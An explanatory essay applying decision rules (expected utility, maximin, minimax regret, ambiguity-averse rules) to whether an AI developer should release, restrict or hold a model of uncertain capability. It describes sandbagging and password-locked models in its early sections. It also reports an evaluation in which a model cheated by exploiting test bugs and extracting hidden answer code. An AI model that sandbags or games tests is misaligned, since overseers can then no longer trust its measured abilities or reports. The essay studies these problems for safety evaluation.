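# Worst-case and Bayesian assumptions about an AI model's capabilities in training and deployment decisions

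## The decision and what is hidden from the developer

A developer that has trained a new AI model does not know everything the model can do. It must use test scores, experience with earlier models and the judgement of its experts to decide whether to train the model further, release it, release it with limits, or hold it back. It can approach this decision in two broad ways. Under a worst-case assumption, the developer acts as though the model has the greatest capability that the evidence does not rule out. Under a Bayesian assumption, it assigns a probability to each possible level of capability and weights each level by that probability. Two developers with the same model and test results can reach different decisions solely because they use different assumptions.

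### The choices

In a full release, the public gets the model with all its functions. A restricted release limits users, functions or outputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the thinking of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, describes one version in which only vetted groups get access to a model with dangerous capabilities, and only for approved uses. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separate screening programs guard against help with chemical and biological weapons, and some trusted users get exemptions. A developer can also hold the model back. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites as a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

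Further training also carries risk, even though no customer is using the model, because a model in training or testing already runs programs and uses tools on real computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident in discussing the risks of developing and testing models internally. By September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for success) on a frontier model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported a proposal in November to apply a similar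 condition to the whole industry, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards suffice before building anything more powerful.

Training a model further is a decision with its own risks, and a developer can do it while withholding the model from the public. Between training and public release is a middle stage, in which the company's employees use the model for practical work. OpenAI treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

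### Capability and thresholds

These choices depend on capability because safeguards take resources and prevent a given harm only if the model could otherwise have contributed to it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That overhead is easier to justify for a model that could help someone shut down a power grid than for one that could not have done much damage.

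A model's capability in a field is what it can accomplish there when somebody brings out its full ability. This differs from what it does on a first attempt at a plainly worded question, and from its propensity, or what it tends to do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that for misuse by people, a developer need only consider the abilities that people can draw out of the model. If the worry is a model acting on its own, abilities that no human has found also count.

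A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless stronger safeguards are in place. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company set two thresholds in each field it tracks. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did. One way to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development. Where OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard,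 the framework required it to halt further development.

Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting this document, so its details may change. But the general arrangement is common in the industry. Anthropic publishes a table that pairs capability thresholds with the safeguards required. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and applies some safeguards before a model reaches them.

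Thresholds of this kind describe what a person could do with a model, or what a model could do alone, and no test measures that directly. Shah and colleagues therefore tie each threshold to a score on a set of test tasks. If a model scores below that level, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm and needs no special protection against it. This argument can fail if the score corresponds poorly to the real-world ability, or if the model scored lower than it could have.

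Before running a test, the developer usually has some expectation about the result, based for instance on how the previous model did and how much more computing went into the new one. The probabilities it assigns to different capability levels before the test are its prior. A prior can be well founded or little more than a guess, and much of the disagreement between the two approaches is about how far a developer should rely on one.

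### How ability stays hidden

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples) that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. Under-elicitation occurs when these methods fall short and evaluators measure less ability than the model has. It can happen even when the model behaves normally. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error in software. Project Naptime later gave the same model better tools and procedures, without retraining it, and it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

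Sandbagging is a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. The score is too low even if the evaluators did everything well, because the model behaves differently on the test than it would elsewhere. "Deliberate" is meant loosely. OpenAI describes sandbagging purely by behaviour, as responses to tests that diverge significantly from performance under real conditions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes several possible origins. A model might reason that a low score serves some goal of its own, or a dishonest developer might train it to fail. It might also happen by accident, when a developer tries to remove a dangerous skill but the training is too shallow, so the model keeps the skill and learns not to show it.

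There is no obvious way to tell a hidden ability from a missing one. Taylor and colleagues studied abilities they had hidden themselves, by training models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. They counted a model as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score by at least ten percentage points on at least one test. The password contained no hint about the answers, so the extra ability must have been in the model already. Outside such an experiment, the developer has no password. Better methods will tend to reduce under-elicitation, but they may not be enough against a model whose behaviour depends on whether it is being tested.

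A model's abilities reside in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can yet read a reliable list of abilities off those numbers. The developer sees only the model's behaviour. The model may not have an accurate picture of its own abilities either, or be able to report them even if it were honest. It is therefore only partly right to say, as people sometimes do, that the model alone "knows" what it can do. For example, password-locked models perform below their ability, but Taylor and colleagues caution that these models may lack any robust conception of themselves as sandbagging.

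A stronger sense of "knows" seems justified in one setting, when a test-taker scores far below chance on a multiple-choice test. With four options, guessing gives about 25% correct answers. A score near zero requires more knowledge, because the test-taker has to recognise the right answers to avoid them. Clinicians have long used this principle to examine patients who may be feigning an impairment, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies it to small language models. When told to underperform, those models favoured particular answer positions and did not avoid the correct answers. So a model told to do badly may not use what it knows about the answers. Shah and colleagues similarly warn that their own sense of "knowing" is broad enough to include a bias that a model has learned as a kind of instinct.

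### What each assumption asks of the developer

Under the worst-case assumption, the developer judges which levels of capability the evidence rules out and plans for the highest level that remains, the plausible maximum. OpenAI's response to sandbagging includes a version of this approach. Evaluators should either find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or use a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out that Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, had reached the Critical level, though it did not claim that Astra had. Because of this possibility, OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

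Much depends on where the developer sets the plausible maximum. If every imaginable ability counted as plausible, the developer would have to treat every model as capable of catastrophe, and testing would be pointless. Shah and colleagues avoid this by assuming that general capability does not make large sudden jumps when the computing and research behind it grow gradually. On that assumption, they need to prepare only for abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, not for arbitrarily capable systems. If the assumption is wrong, their plausible maximum is too low.

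A Bayesian developer has to do more than a worst-case developer, because they must assign a probability to each capability level. Suppose two teams accept that their model might be above a threshold, but one puts the chance at one in three and the other at one in a thousand. A Bayesian developer may well treat these cases differently, while a worst-case developer treats them alike if one in a thousand still counts as plausible. Defenders of the worst-case assumption can reply that nobody can say which figure is right, and that such a large decision should not depend on it. The Bayesian can answer that the worst-case developer makes the same judgement more crudely when deciding which levels to exclude as implausible. A developer can adopt either assumption without believing it. For example, they can plan for the plausible maximum while thinking the model is unlikely to be anywhere near it.

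Both assumptions concern a model's capabilities, which are separate from its intentions. A highly capable model with no hostile intent can still do great harm by obeying a criminal. Shah and colleagues class this as misuse, where the user is the adversary, and distinguish it from misalignment, where the AI system is the adversary. A developer can also suppose that a model is hostile but too weak to accomplish much. AI control is the study of how to use models safely even if they work against their developers. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* explains that this work tries to estimate how good models are at carrying out harmful actions rather than assuming they are arbitrarily good at it, although people sometimes describe AI control as assuming the worst in every respect.

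Anthropic lists evidence that a model is unable to carry out irreversible sabotage and evidence that it lacks the propensity to sabotage as separate parts of a safety argument. OpenAI's announcement about Astra addressed the model's ability and implied nothing about its motives. Motives can still affect the capability estimate, because a model that would gain from a low score has a reason to sandbag.

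### A numerical example

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a finished model and does not know whether it is above or below a capability threshold. The developer can release the model fully, release it with restrictions, or hold it for now.

| Decision | Model is below the threshold | Model is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | −190 |
| Restricted release | 7 | −8 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

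The numbers are hypothetical. Each is the total value of an outcome to everyone it affects, including the company, its customers and the general public. The units are arbitrary, so only the relative sizes matter. A model below the threshold is useful and fairly safe, so its full release is worth 10. Full release of a model above the threshold brings the same 10 in benefits but also 200 in harm, for a total of −190. The 200 is an average that includes the chance that nobody ever misuses the model, so capability is the only uncertainty in the table. Restrictions make the model less useful to legitimate users, which lowers the value of releasing a model below the threshold from 10 to 7. For a model above it, they prevent most of the harm but not all of it.

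Holding scores 0 in both columns because it is the baseline for the other figures. This favors holding, since delay has disadvantages in practice. Anews reported that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September 2026 as a reason for common standards. The table also reduces a range of capability to two columns, although harm would probably rise gradually. It has no row for further training, whose value depends on later decisions.

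The table also omits the likelihood of each column. A Bayesian developer has to supply it before using the table, whereas a worst-case developer only needs to judge whether the right-hand column is still plausible. If the developer knew which column applied, full release would be best below the threshold and holding would be best above it. Restricted release is best in neither column, so a developer has a reason to choose it only when it does not know which column applies.

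## How worst-case and Bayesian rules choose

Maximizing expected utility, the Bayesian rule, requires a single probability that the model is above the capability threshold. Maximin, minimax regret and a rule by the economist Leonid Hurwicz require no probability. Other rules accept a range of probabilities, which suits a developer who knows something about the chances but cannot defend a single probability.

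### Expected utility

Let p stand for the probability that the model is above the threshold. An option's expected utility is the average of its two values, weighted by probability:

Expected utility = (1 − p) × value below the threshold + p × value above the threshold

The developer picks the option with the highest result. Full release gives 10 − 200p, restricted release gives 7 − 15p, and holding gives 0.

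| Chance of being above the threshold | Full release | Restricted release | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.8 | 6.99 | 0 |
| 1% | 8 | 6.85 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 10% | −10 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 50% | −90 | −0.5 | 0 |

Full and restricted release tie when 10 − 200p = 7 − 15p, which gives p = 3/185, or about 1.6%. Restricted release and holding tie at p = 7/15, or about 47%. A Bayesian developer therefore releases the model fully if p is below 1.6%, restricts it if p is between 1.6% and 47%, and holds it if p is higher.

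The lower cut-off is so low because the two possible mistakes differ greatly in size. Restricting a model that is below the threshold loses 3, while fully releasing one that is above it loses 182 more than restricting it. If restricted release were not available, the developer would release fully at probabilities up to 5% and hold above that. Adding the restricted option replaces full release over part of that range, and replaces holding over a much wider range.

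John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from axioms in the 1940s, for gambles with known odds. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the rule to choices where the odds are not given. He proposed conditions that he thought a reasonable person would want their preferences between actions to meet, and proved that anyone whose preferences meet them behaves as though they had a probability for every event and maximised expected utility. Under one of these conditions, the sure-thing principle, a case in which two options have the same payoff should not affect the choice between them. For example, a developer comparing two safeguards that work equally well for models below the threshold should choose by how they work above it.

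Savage's argument is about consistency, so it does not require good statistics, but it does not ensure that p is accurate either. Two developers who put p at 0.5% and 20% can both satisfy every axiom and still make different decisions about the same model.

### Rules that need no probability

Under maximin, the developer finds the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. If v(a, s) is the value of option a in state s, the developer picks the a with the largest minimum of v(a, s) over all states s. The worst outcomes are −190 for full release, −8 for restricted release and 0 for holding, so the developer holds the model.

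Von Neumann and Morgenstern used this rule for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and in 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald extended it to uncertainty in general. In these two-player games, the opponent is trying to bring about the player's worst outcome. Nobody chooses a model's capability to hurt the developer, although the comparison to an opponent fits better if the model can hide its abilities.

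Under maximin, even strong evidence may not change a decision. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, considers a planner who knows how well an existing policy works but knows only how people voted on its replacement. Suppose that the existing policy gives everyone a welfare of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and that 90% vote to replace it. If people vote for whichever policy is better for them, the average welfare under the new policy must be between 0.54 and 0.96. A maximin planner keeps the old policy because 0.54 is less than 0.6, and would do so even if 99% had voted to replace it. Manski proves that this holds for any vote, since the lowest possible welfare under the new policy is always below the known welfare under the old one. Similarly, no test result changes the developer's decision to hold until the developer can rule out the right-hand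 column altogether.

The choice of baseline also affects maximin. The payoff table scores holding as 0 in both columns. Suppose the developer instead counts missed benefits as losses and subtracts 10 from every figure in the left-hand column. Full release then scores 0 there, restricted release −3 and holding −10. The differences between the options in each column are unchanged, but the worst outcomes are now −190, −8 and −10, so maximin picks restricted release. The adjustment doesn't change which option has the highest expected utility, because it lowers every option's expected utility by the same amount. Maximin now also gives a different answer from the worst-case assumption as the previous section defined it. A developer who acts as though the model is above the threshold would still hold, since holding remains the best option in the right-hand column.

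Savage's minimax regret, from 1951, measures every column from its best entry. The regret of an option in a given state is the best value available in that state minus the value of the option:

Regret(a, s) = max v(b, s) over all options b − v(a, s)

The developer picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Decision | Regret if below | Regret if above | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
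| Full release | 0 | 190 | 190 |
| Restricted release | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Hold | 10 | 0 | 10 |

This gives restricted release by a small margin. If restricted release above the threshold were worth −11 rather than −8, the developer would hold. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, traces the rule's current use in research on policy choice to a 2004 paper by Charles Manski. Opocher also suggests thinking of the largest regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay if they had to compensate people for every wrong decision.

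Minimax regret has the advantage of taking missed benefits into account. In the voting example, keeping the old policy could forgo 0.36 in welfare, while adopting the new one could lose at most 0.06, so a planner who minimises regret adopts the new policy. Manski shows that this planner always makes the same choice as a Bayesian whose estimate is the midpoint of the possible range.

Under this rule, however, losing an option that the developer was not going to use can, oddly, change its choice. In the developer's table, suppose a regulator bans full release. Restricted release is then the best option if the model is below the threshold, so the regret from holding falls from 10 to 7. The regret from restricted release is still 8 if the model is above the threshold, so the developer switches from restricting to holding. With only two options left, minimising regret leads to the same choice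 as giving each column a probability of 50%, so a Bayesian with those probabilities would also hold.

Hurwicz proposed a compromise, also in 1951. The developer chooses a degree of optimism α between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

α × best outcome + (1 − α) × worst outcome

At α = 0 this rule is maximin. In the example, the developer holds if α is below 53%, restricts if it is between 53% and 98.4%, and releases fully above that. These are the Bayesian cut-offs with 1 − α in place of p, because no option does better when the model is above the threshold than when it is below. But α describes how optimistic the developer is by temperament. A reassuring test result is a reason to lower p, but it is hard to see why it should raise α.

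### Ellsberg's urns and ambiguity

Most developers have some idea of the chances, but few can defend a precise figure. Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people in this position do not act on any single probability. He asked people to imagine two urns, each containing 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn I has an unknown mix, with anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls, and Urn II has exactly 50 of each colour. People bet on a colour and win $100 if they draw it.

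People typically do not mind which colour they bet on within either urn, but most would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and likewise for black. No probabilities fit these choices. They imply that red and black are each likelier in Urn II than in Urn I, but the two probabilities must add up to 1 in each urn, so they cannot both be higher in Urn II. Ellsberg gathered his answers under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions," but he cited a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman that supported them. A small minority preferred the unknown urn, which violates Savage's axioms just as much. Savage broke his own axioms when he considered such bets in 1958.

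Ambiguity is uncertainty about which probabilities are right, whereas under risk the probabilities are known. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options whose value depends less on uncertain probabilities. It differs from maximin. Someone who followed maximin would not care which urn they drew from, because every bet on the urns pays $0 at worst. Ellsberg concluded that many people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates, without expecting the worst. A developer whose best estimate of p is 1%, but who acts as though it were 2%, would choose a restricted release instead of a full one.

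*Ellsberg Meets Keynes at an Urn* (Chew, Miao and Zhong, 2023) notes that John Maynard Keynes described the same aversion in 1921, before Ellsberg. The paper's two experiments found substantial links between people's attitudes toward ambiguity and toward uncertainty with almost objective odds, which suggests that the aversion has something in common across different kinds of uncertainty. Such evidence shows how people choose, but it cannot settle how a developer should choose. Ellsberg recorded the opposing view, favoured by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, that people who make these choices need more practice in following Savage's axioms.

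### Choosing with a range of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that they published in a journal in 1989, turned ambiguity aversion into a decision rule. They suggest that someone facing the unknown urn has too little information to form one prior and so considers a set of them. Under their rule, maxmin expected utility, the person computes each option's expected utility under every prior in the set, notes the lowest result, and picks the option whose lowest result is highest:

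Choose the a with the largest value of min EU(a, p), where the minimum runs over every p in the set

Suppose someone thinks that Urn I has between 40 and 60 red balls and values each dollar equally. A bet on either colour from that urn could then be worth as little as $40 on average, while a bet on Urn II is worth exactly $50. Under the rule, they would therefore prefer Urn II for either colour, and no single probability of drawing red from Urn I could produce both preferences.

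Like Savage, Gilboa and Schmeidler derive their rule from conditions on preferences. They weaken a standard condition, which requires a preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed with any third option. Their version requires this only when the third option has the same value in every state. They also add a condition for uncertainty aversion, which requires that if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either. A mixture can be better because it can hedge. For example, someone who splits a bet on Urn I equally between red and black receives $50 whichever colour comes up, which removes the ambiguity. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person meets all their conditions exactly when that person follows the maxmin rule for some utility function and some set of priors. A person can therefore depart from a single prior and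 still choose systematically.

Suppose the developer's experts put p anywhere between 1% and 10%. The lowest expected utility is −10 for full release, 5.5 for restricted release and 0 for holding, so the developer chooses restricted release. No option gains value as p rises, so each option's expected utility is at its lowest when p is 10%. In this example, a developer using the rule therefore always makes the same choice as a Bayesian who sets p at the top of the range. The rule gives the same answer as maximin if the range runs from 0 to 100%, and becomes ordinary expected utility if the range shrinks to a single figure.

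Ambiguity can change the decision even when the average estimate stays the same. If a long record of similar models supports a p of 1.5%, full release is worth 7 and restricted release about 6.8, so the developer releases fully. Suppose instead that there is no such record and the estimates run from 0.5% to 2.5%. At 2.5%, full release is worth 5 and restricted release about 6.6, so a developer who follows maxmin expected utility chooses restricted release. A Bayesian who averages the estimates still gets 1.5% and releases fully.

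The range can reflect both how little a developer knows and how cautious it is. In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) set out to separate how much ambiguity a person faces from how much the person dislikes it. In an earlier version of the paper, they object that the set of priors in the maxmin rule generally mixes the two. If one developer uses a range of 1% to 10% and another uses 1% to 30%, an outsider trying to check their reasoning cannot tell whether the second developer knows less or is more cautious.

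Their alternative gives each prior a weight of its own:

V(a) = sum over all p of μ(p) × φ(EU(a, p))

Here μ(p) is how much the person believes in each prior, and the function φ expresses their attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to expected utility with an averaged prior. If φ is concave, meaning that it rises ever more slowly, a drop in expected utility under one prior counts for more than an equal gain under another. As aversion to ambiguity grows without limit, the rule approaches maxmin expected utility over the same priors. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later gave this model a new axiomatic foundation and studied in detail the case where a person believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. That belief is more natural for an urn from which people can keep drawing balls than for a one-off judgement about a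 new model.

### The price of caution

A developer who restricts the model because of the 10% figure may be giving up value unnecessarily. If the right figure is 1%, full release is worth 8 and restricted release 6.85, so restricting the model loses 1.15. If the right figure is 10%, full release is worth −10 and restricted release 5.5, so restricting the model is better by 15.5.

A Bayesian who is unsure which of the two figures is right can give the higher one a credence q. Restricting is better if 15.5q is greater than 1.15(1 − q), that is, if q is more than 6.9%. At that credence the averaged p is 1.6%, the same cut-off as before. So a Bayesian who is over 90% sure that the lower figure is right may still make the same choice as the developer who plans for the higher one.

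In the smooth model, a developer that is more averse to ambiguity needs less credence in the 10% figure before it restricts. Klibanoff and colleagues give the form φ(x) = −(1/k)e^(−kx), in which k is the strength of the aversion and does not depend on how well off the person is. With k at 0.1, the developer restricts once its credence passes 2.5%, and with k at 0.2, once it passes about 0.7%. But there is no special reason to use these values of k, and a developer who picked one after seeing the result could justify almost any degree of caution.

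Holding the model is worth 6.85 less than restricted release if p is 1% and 5.5 less if p is 10%, so it isn't worthwhile at any probability in the range. This result depends on the payoff table's assumption that restrictions work well, cutting the harm from 200 to 15. If they prevented only half the harm, restricted release would be worth −93 when the model is above the threshold. A Bayesian would then restrict only if p were between 3% and 7%, and hold if p were higher. Maxmin expected utility over the range from 1% to 10% would now favour holding, and so would minimax regret. How well the restrictions work can therefore matter as much as which rule the developer follows.

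### When the approaches agree

With the original payoffs, the best choice depends on which of three bands p falls in: below 1.6%, between 1.6% and 47%, or above 47%. A Bayesian and a developer who plans for the top of a range make the same choice whenever the Bayesian's averaged p and the top of the range are in the same band. This is always the case when the whole range is inside one band. For example, every figure in a range of 2% to 40% favours restricted release, so people who accept that range have no reason to argue about priors. If the top of the range is 1%, both developers choose full release.

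*Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2010) calls a preference for one option over another objectively rational if the preferred option has at least as high an expected utility under every prior in the set. The preference is subjectively rational if the preferred option's lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the other's. When the range is 1% to 10%, preferring restricted release to holding is both objectively and subjectively rational. Preferring restricted release to full release is only subjectively rational, because full release has higher expected utility at 1%.

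A developer could follow the economist Truman Bewley and decline to rank two options unless one is better under every prior. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, propose a less demanding test, in which one option has to be better in both the best and the worst case. Full release has the better best case, 8 against 6.85, and restricted release has the better worst case, so this test does not rank them either. Bardier and colleagues show how to complete such a ranking with a weighted average of the two cases, applying Hurwicz's idea to expected utilities. The developer would then release fully only if it put more than 93% of the weight on the best case.

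A maximin developer always chooses differently from a Bayesian who puts p below 47%. If evidence lowers p from 60% to 10% and then to 0.1%, the Bayesian goes from holding the model to restricting it to releasing it fully, while the maximin developer holds it throughout. The other worst-case rules can lead to the same choices as a Bayesian's over a wide range of p, so an outsider who sees only that a developer restricted its model learns little about how the developer reached that decision.

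### Whether remote possibilities should decide

The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argued that maximin is irrational because it lets the worst outcome determine a decision however unlikely that outcome is. He was reviewing the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, which relied on the rule. Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires the person to stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the job. The same reasoning would stop people from ever crossing a street.

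Maximin has this property in the payoff table. If the chance of being above the threshold is one in a million, full release has an expected payoff of 9.9998, and the maximin developer gives up all of it. The developer could dismiss such small chances as implausible, but its decision would then change abruptly at the cutoff. If it ignores chances below one in a thousand, it holds the model when p is just above that figure and releases it fully when p is just below. It never chooses restricted release, although that is the Bayesian choice over nearly half of all possible values of p.

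Defenders of worst-case rules can reply that Harsanyi's traveller faces risk, not ambiguity, because the traveller can look up how often planes have crashed over many past flights. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that Wald recommended the worst-case approach for situations where a prior does not exist or the decision-maker does not know it. A developer assessing a new ability may have no comparable record, and so no single prior it can defend.

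This reply is a better defence of maxmin expected utility than of maximin. A developer that cannot choose between 0.1% and 1% may still have good grounds for excluding 60%, and maximin makes no use of that knowledge. With a range from 0.1% to 1%, maxmin expected utility favours full release, even though the worst outcome remains possible. The same rule would let Harsanyi's traveller take the Chicago job if even the highest credible estimate of the crash risk were low enough. Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when its choice has about as much expected utility as the best option. His objection still partly applies to maxmin expected utility if the developer sets the top of the range carelessly. Raising the top from 1% to 2% changes the choice from full to restricted release, even if the developer thinks the higher figure is very unlikely to be right.

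## What tests and forecasts reveal about a model's capability

To set its range of probabilities carefully, a developer can test the model and draw on earlier models, trends and expert forecasts. Tests can miss abilities that a model has, and several recent forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, so the developer has to judge how far to correct for both.

### Success and failure in a test

If a model completes a task in a test, evaluators know that it can do at least that much, which Barnett and Thiergart call a lower bound on capability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the evaluators may not have elicited an ability the model has. Nobody has a principled way to rule this out, so Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot establish an upper bound.

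A model that fails a test may also succeed later without any retraining. Suppose a dangerous task requires several skills, and the model has some of them and narrowly lacks the rest. It might learn the missing skills from material in a user's prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A model that narrowly fails every component of a task could therefore be much closer to completing the whole task than one would infer from its scores.

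Even a successful result predicts a model's performance on the test better than its performance in the outside world. If a model correctly answers 60% of the questions it is given from a standard cybersecurity set, it will probably do about as well on other questions from that set. But attackers face problems that aren't in the set, and they may find approaches that the evaluators never tried.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that a failure to find dangerous abilities could in principle be reassuring about misuse, provided that evaluators are better than attackers at finding them. Evaluators might have a version of the model without safety training, for example, or permission to fine-tune it. If they still cannot use it to cause harm, a criminal with fewer resources probably cannot either. Evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett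 and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state, and that tests in 2024 fell short of the standard needed for such reassurance.

To a Bayesian, a failed test can lower the probability that a model has an ability without proving that the ability is absent. How far it lowers that probability depends on how often evaluators miss abilities that models have.

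### How much tests have missed

GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 100% on buffer overflow vulnerabilities is an unusually clear measurement of under-elicitation, because the model stayed the same. The measurement is old, though, and Barnett and Thiergart suggested that later models might depend less on specialised tools because developers would train them for this kind of work. They called that prediction very uncertain.

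Newer figures suggest that measurements still depend heavily on method, but they do not isolate the effect of elicitation as cleanly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve relating this time to the model's chance of success. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Its 80% time horizon is usually shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

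In January 2026, METR (2026) remeasured several existing models with new tasks and new testing infrastructure. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR changed the tasks and the infrastructure together, so nobody can attribute these shifts to elicitation alone. The falls show that better measurement can lower an estimate of a model's ability.

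Published research also tends to test models weaker than the strongest publicly available, which is a problem for developers that rely on it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to compare the language models evaluated in academic papers with the strongest model publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers do not state when the testing took place, so the dates are often estimates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

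These gaps compare different models, and Gringras and Salahshoor do not claim that the papers' conclusions would have changed with stronger models. But they also found that only about a fifth of full-text articles on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Small losses from imperfect settings can add up. In their illustration, nine settings that each preserve 90% of a model's performance together leave 39% of it, if the effects are independent. They caution that in practice the settings interact and can partly compensate for one another.

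### Three estimates for one model

Scoring can matter more than elicitation. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same basic setup. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits into its interim submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways.

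| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos by the usual method, but far ahead of both by the most generous one. A third option, discarding the cheating attempts, left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

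None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting the attempt as a success overstates the model's skill at software work, because copying an answer key does not show an ability to solve the problem. Counting it as a failure may understate that skill, because the model might have solved the problem honestly if it had not found a shortcut. The cheating is also evidence that the model can find and exploit a flaw in the test environment, which may be more relevant to a cybersecurity threshold than finishing the assigned task.

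METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, although METR states that this review did not change its conclusions.

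This is close to Bayesian reasoning, in which the estimate depends mostly on the prior when a test result is nearly uninformative. A worst-case developer, who works from the plausible maximum, would have to decide whether the evidence excludes 270 hours or more. The test alone does not exclude it, so the developer would also need some confidence in the trend to rule it out.

### Updating on a test result

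Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should move a prior:

P(above | result) = p × P(result | above) ÷ [p × P(result | above) + (1 − p) × P(result | below)]

Here p is the prior, and P(result | above) is the chance of getting that result if the model is above the threshold. In the numerical example, suppose that p is 10% and that the test gives the right answer nine times in ten, whichever side of the threshold the model is on. Suppose also that the model tries its best, so there is no sandbagging. Out of 1,000 such cases, the developer should expect these results:

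| | Worrying result | Reassuring result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is above the threshold | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Model is below the threshold | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

After a reassuring result, the probability that the model is above the threshold is 10 in 820, or 1.2%, which is below the 1.6% cut-off, so the developer releases the model fully. After a worrying result, the probability is 90 in 180, or 50%, which is above the 47% cut-off, so the developer holds the model. The probability is only 50% after a worrying result from a 90% accurate test because models below the threshold are nine times as common in this example, so they produce as many false alarms as there are true ones.

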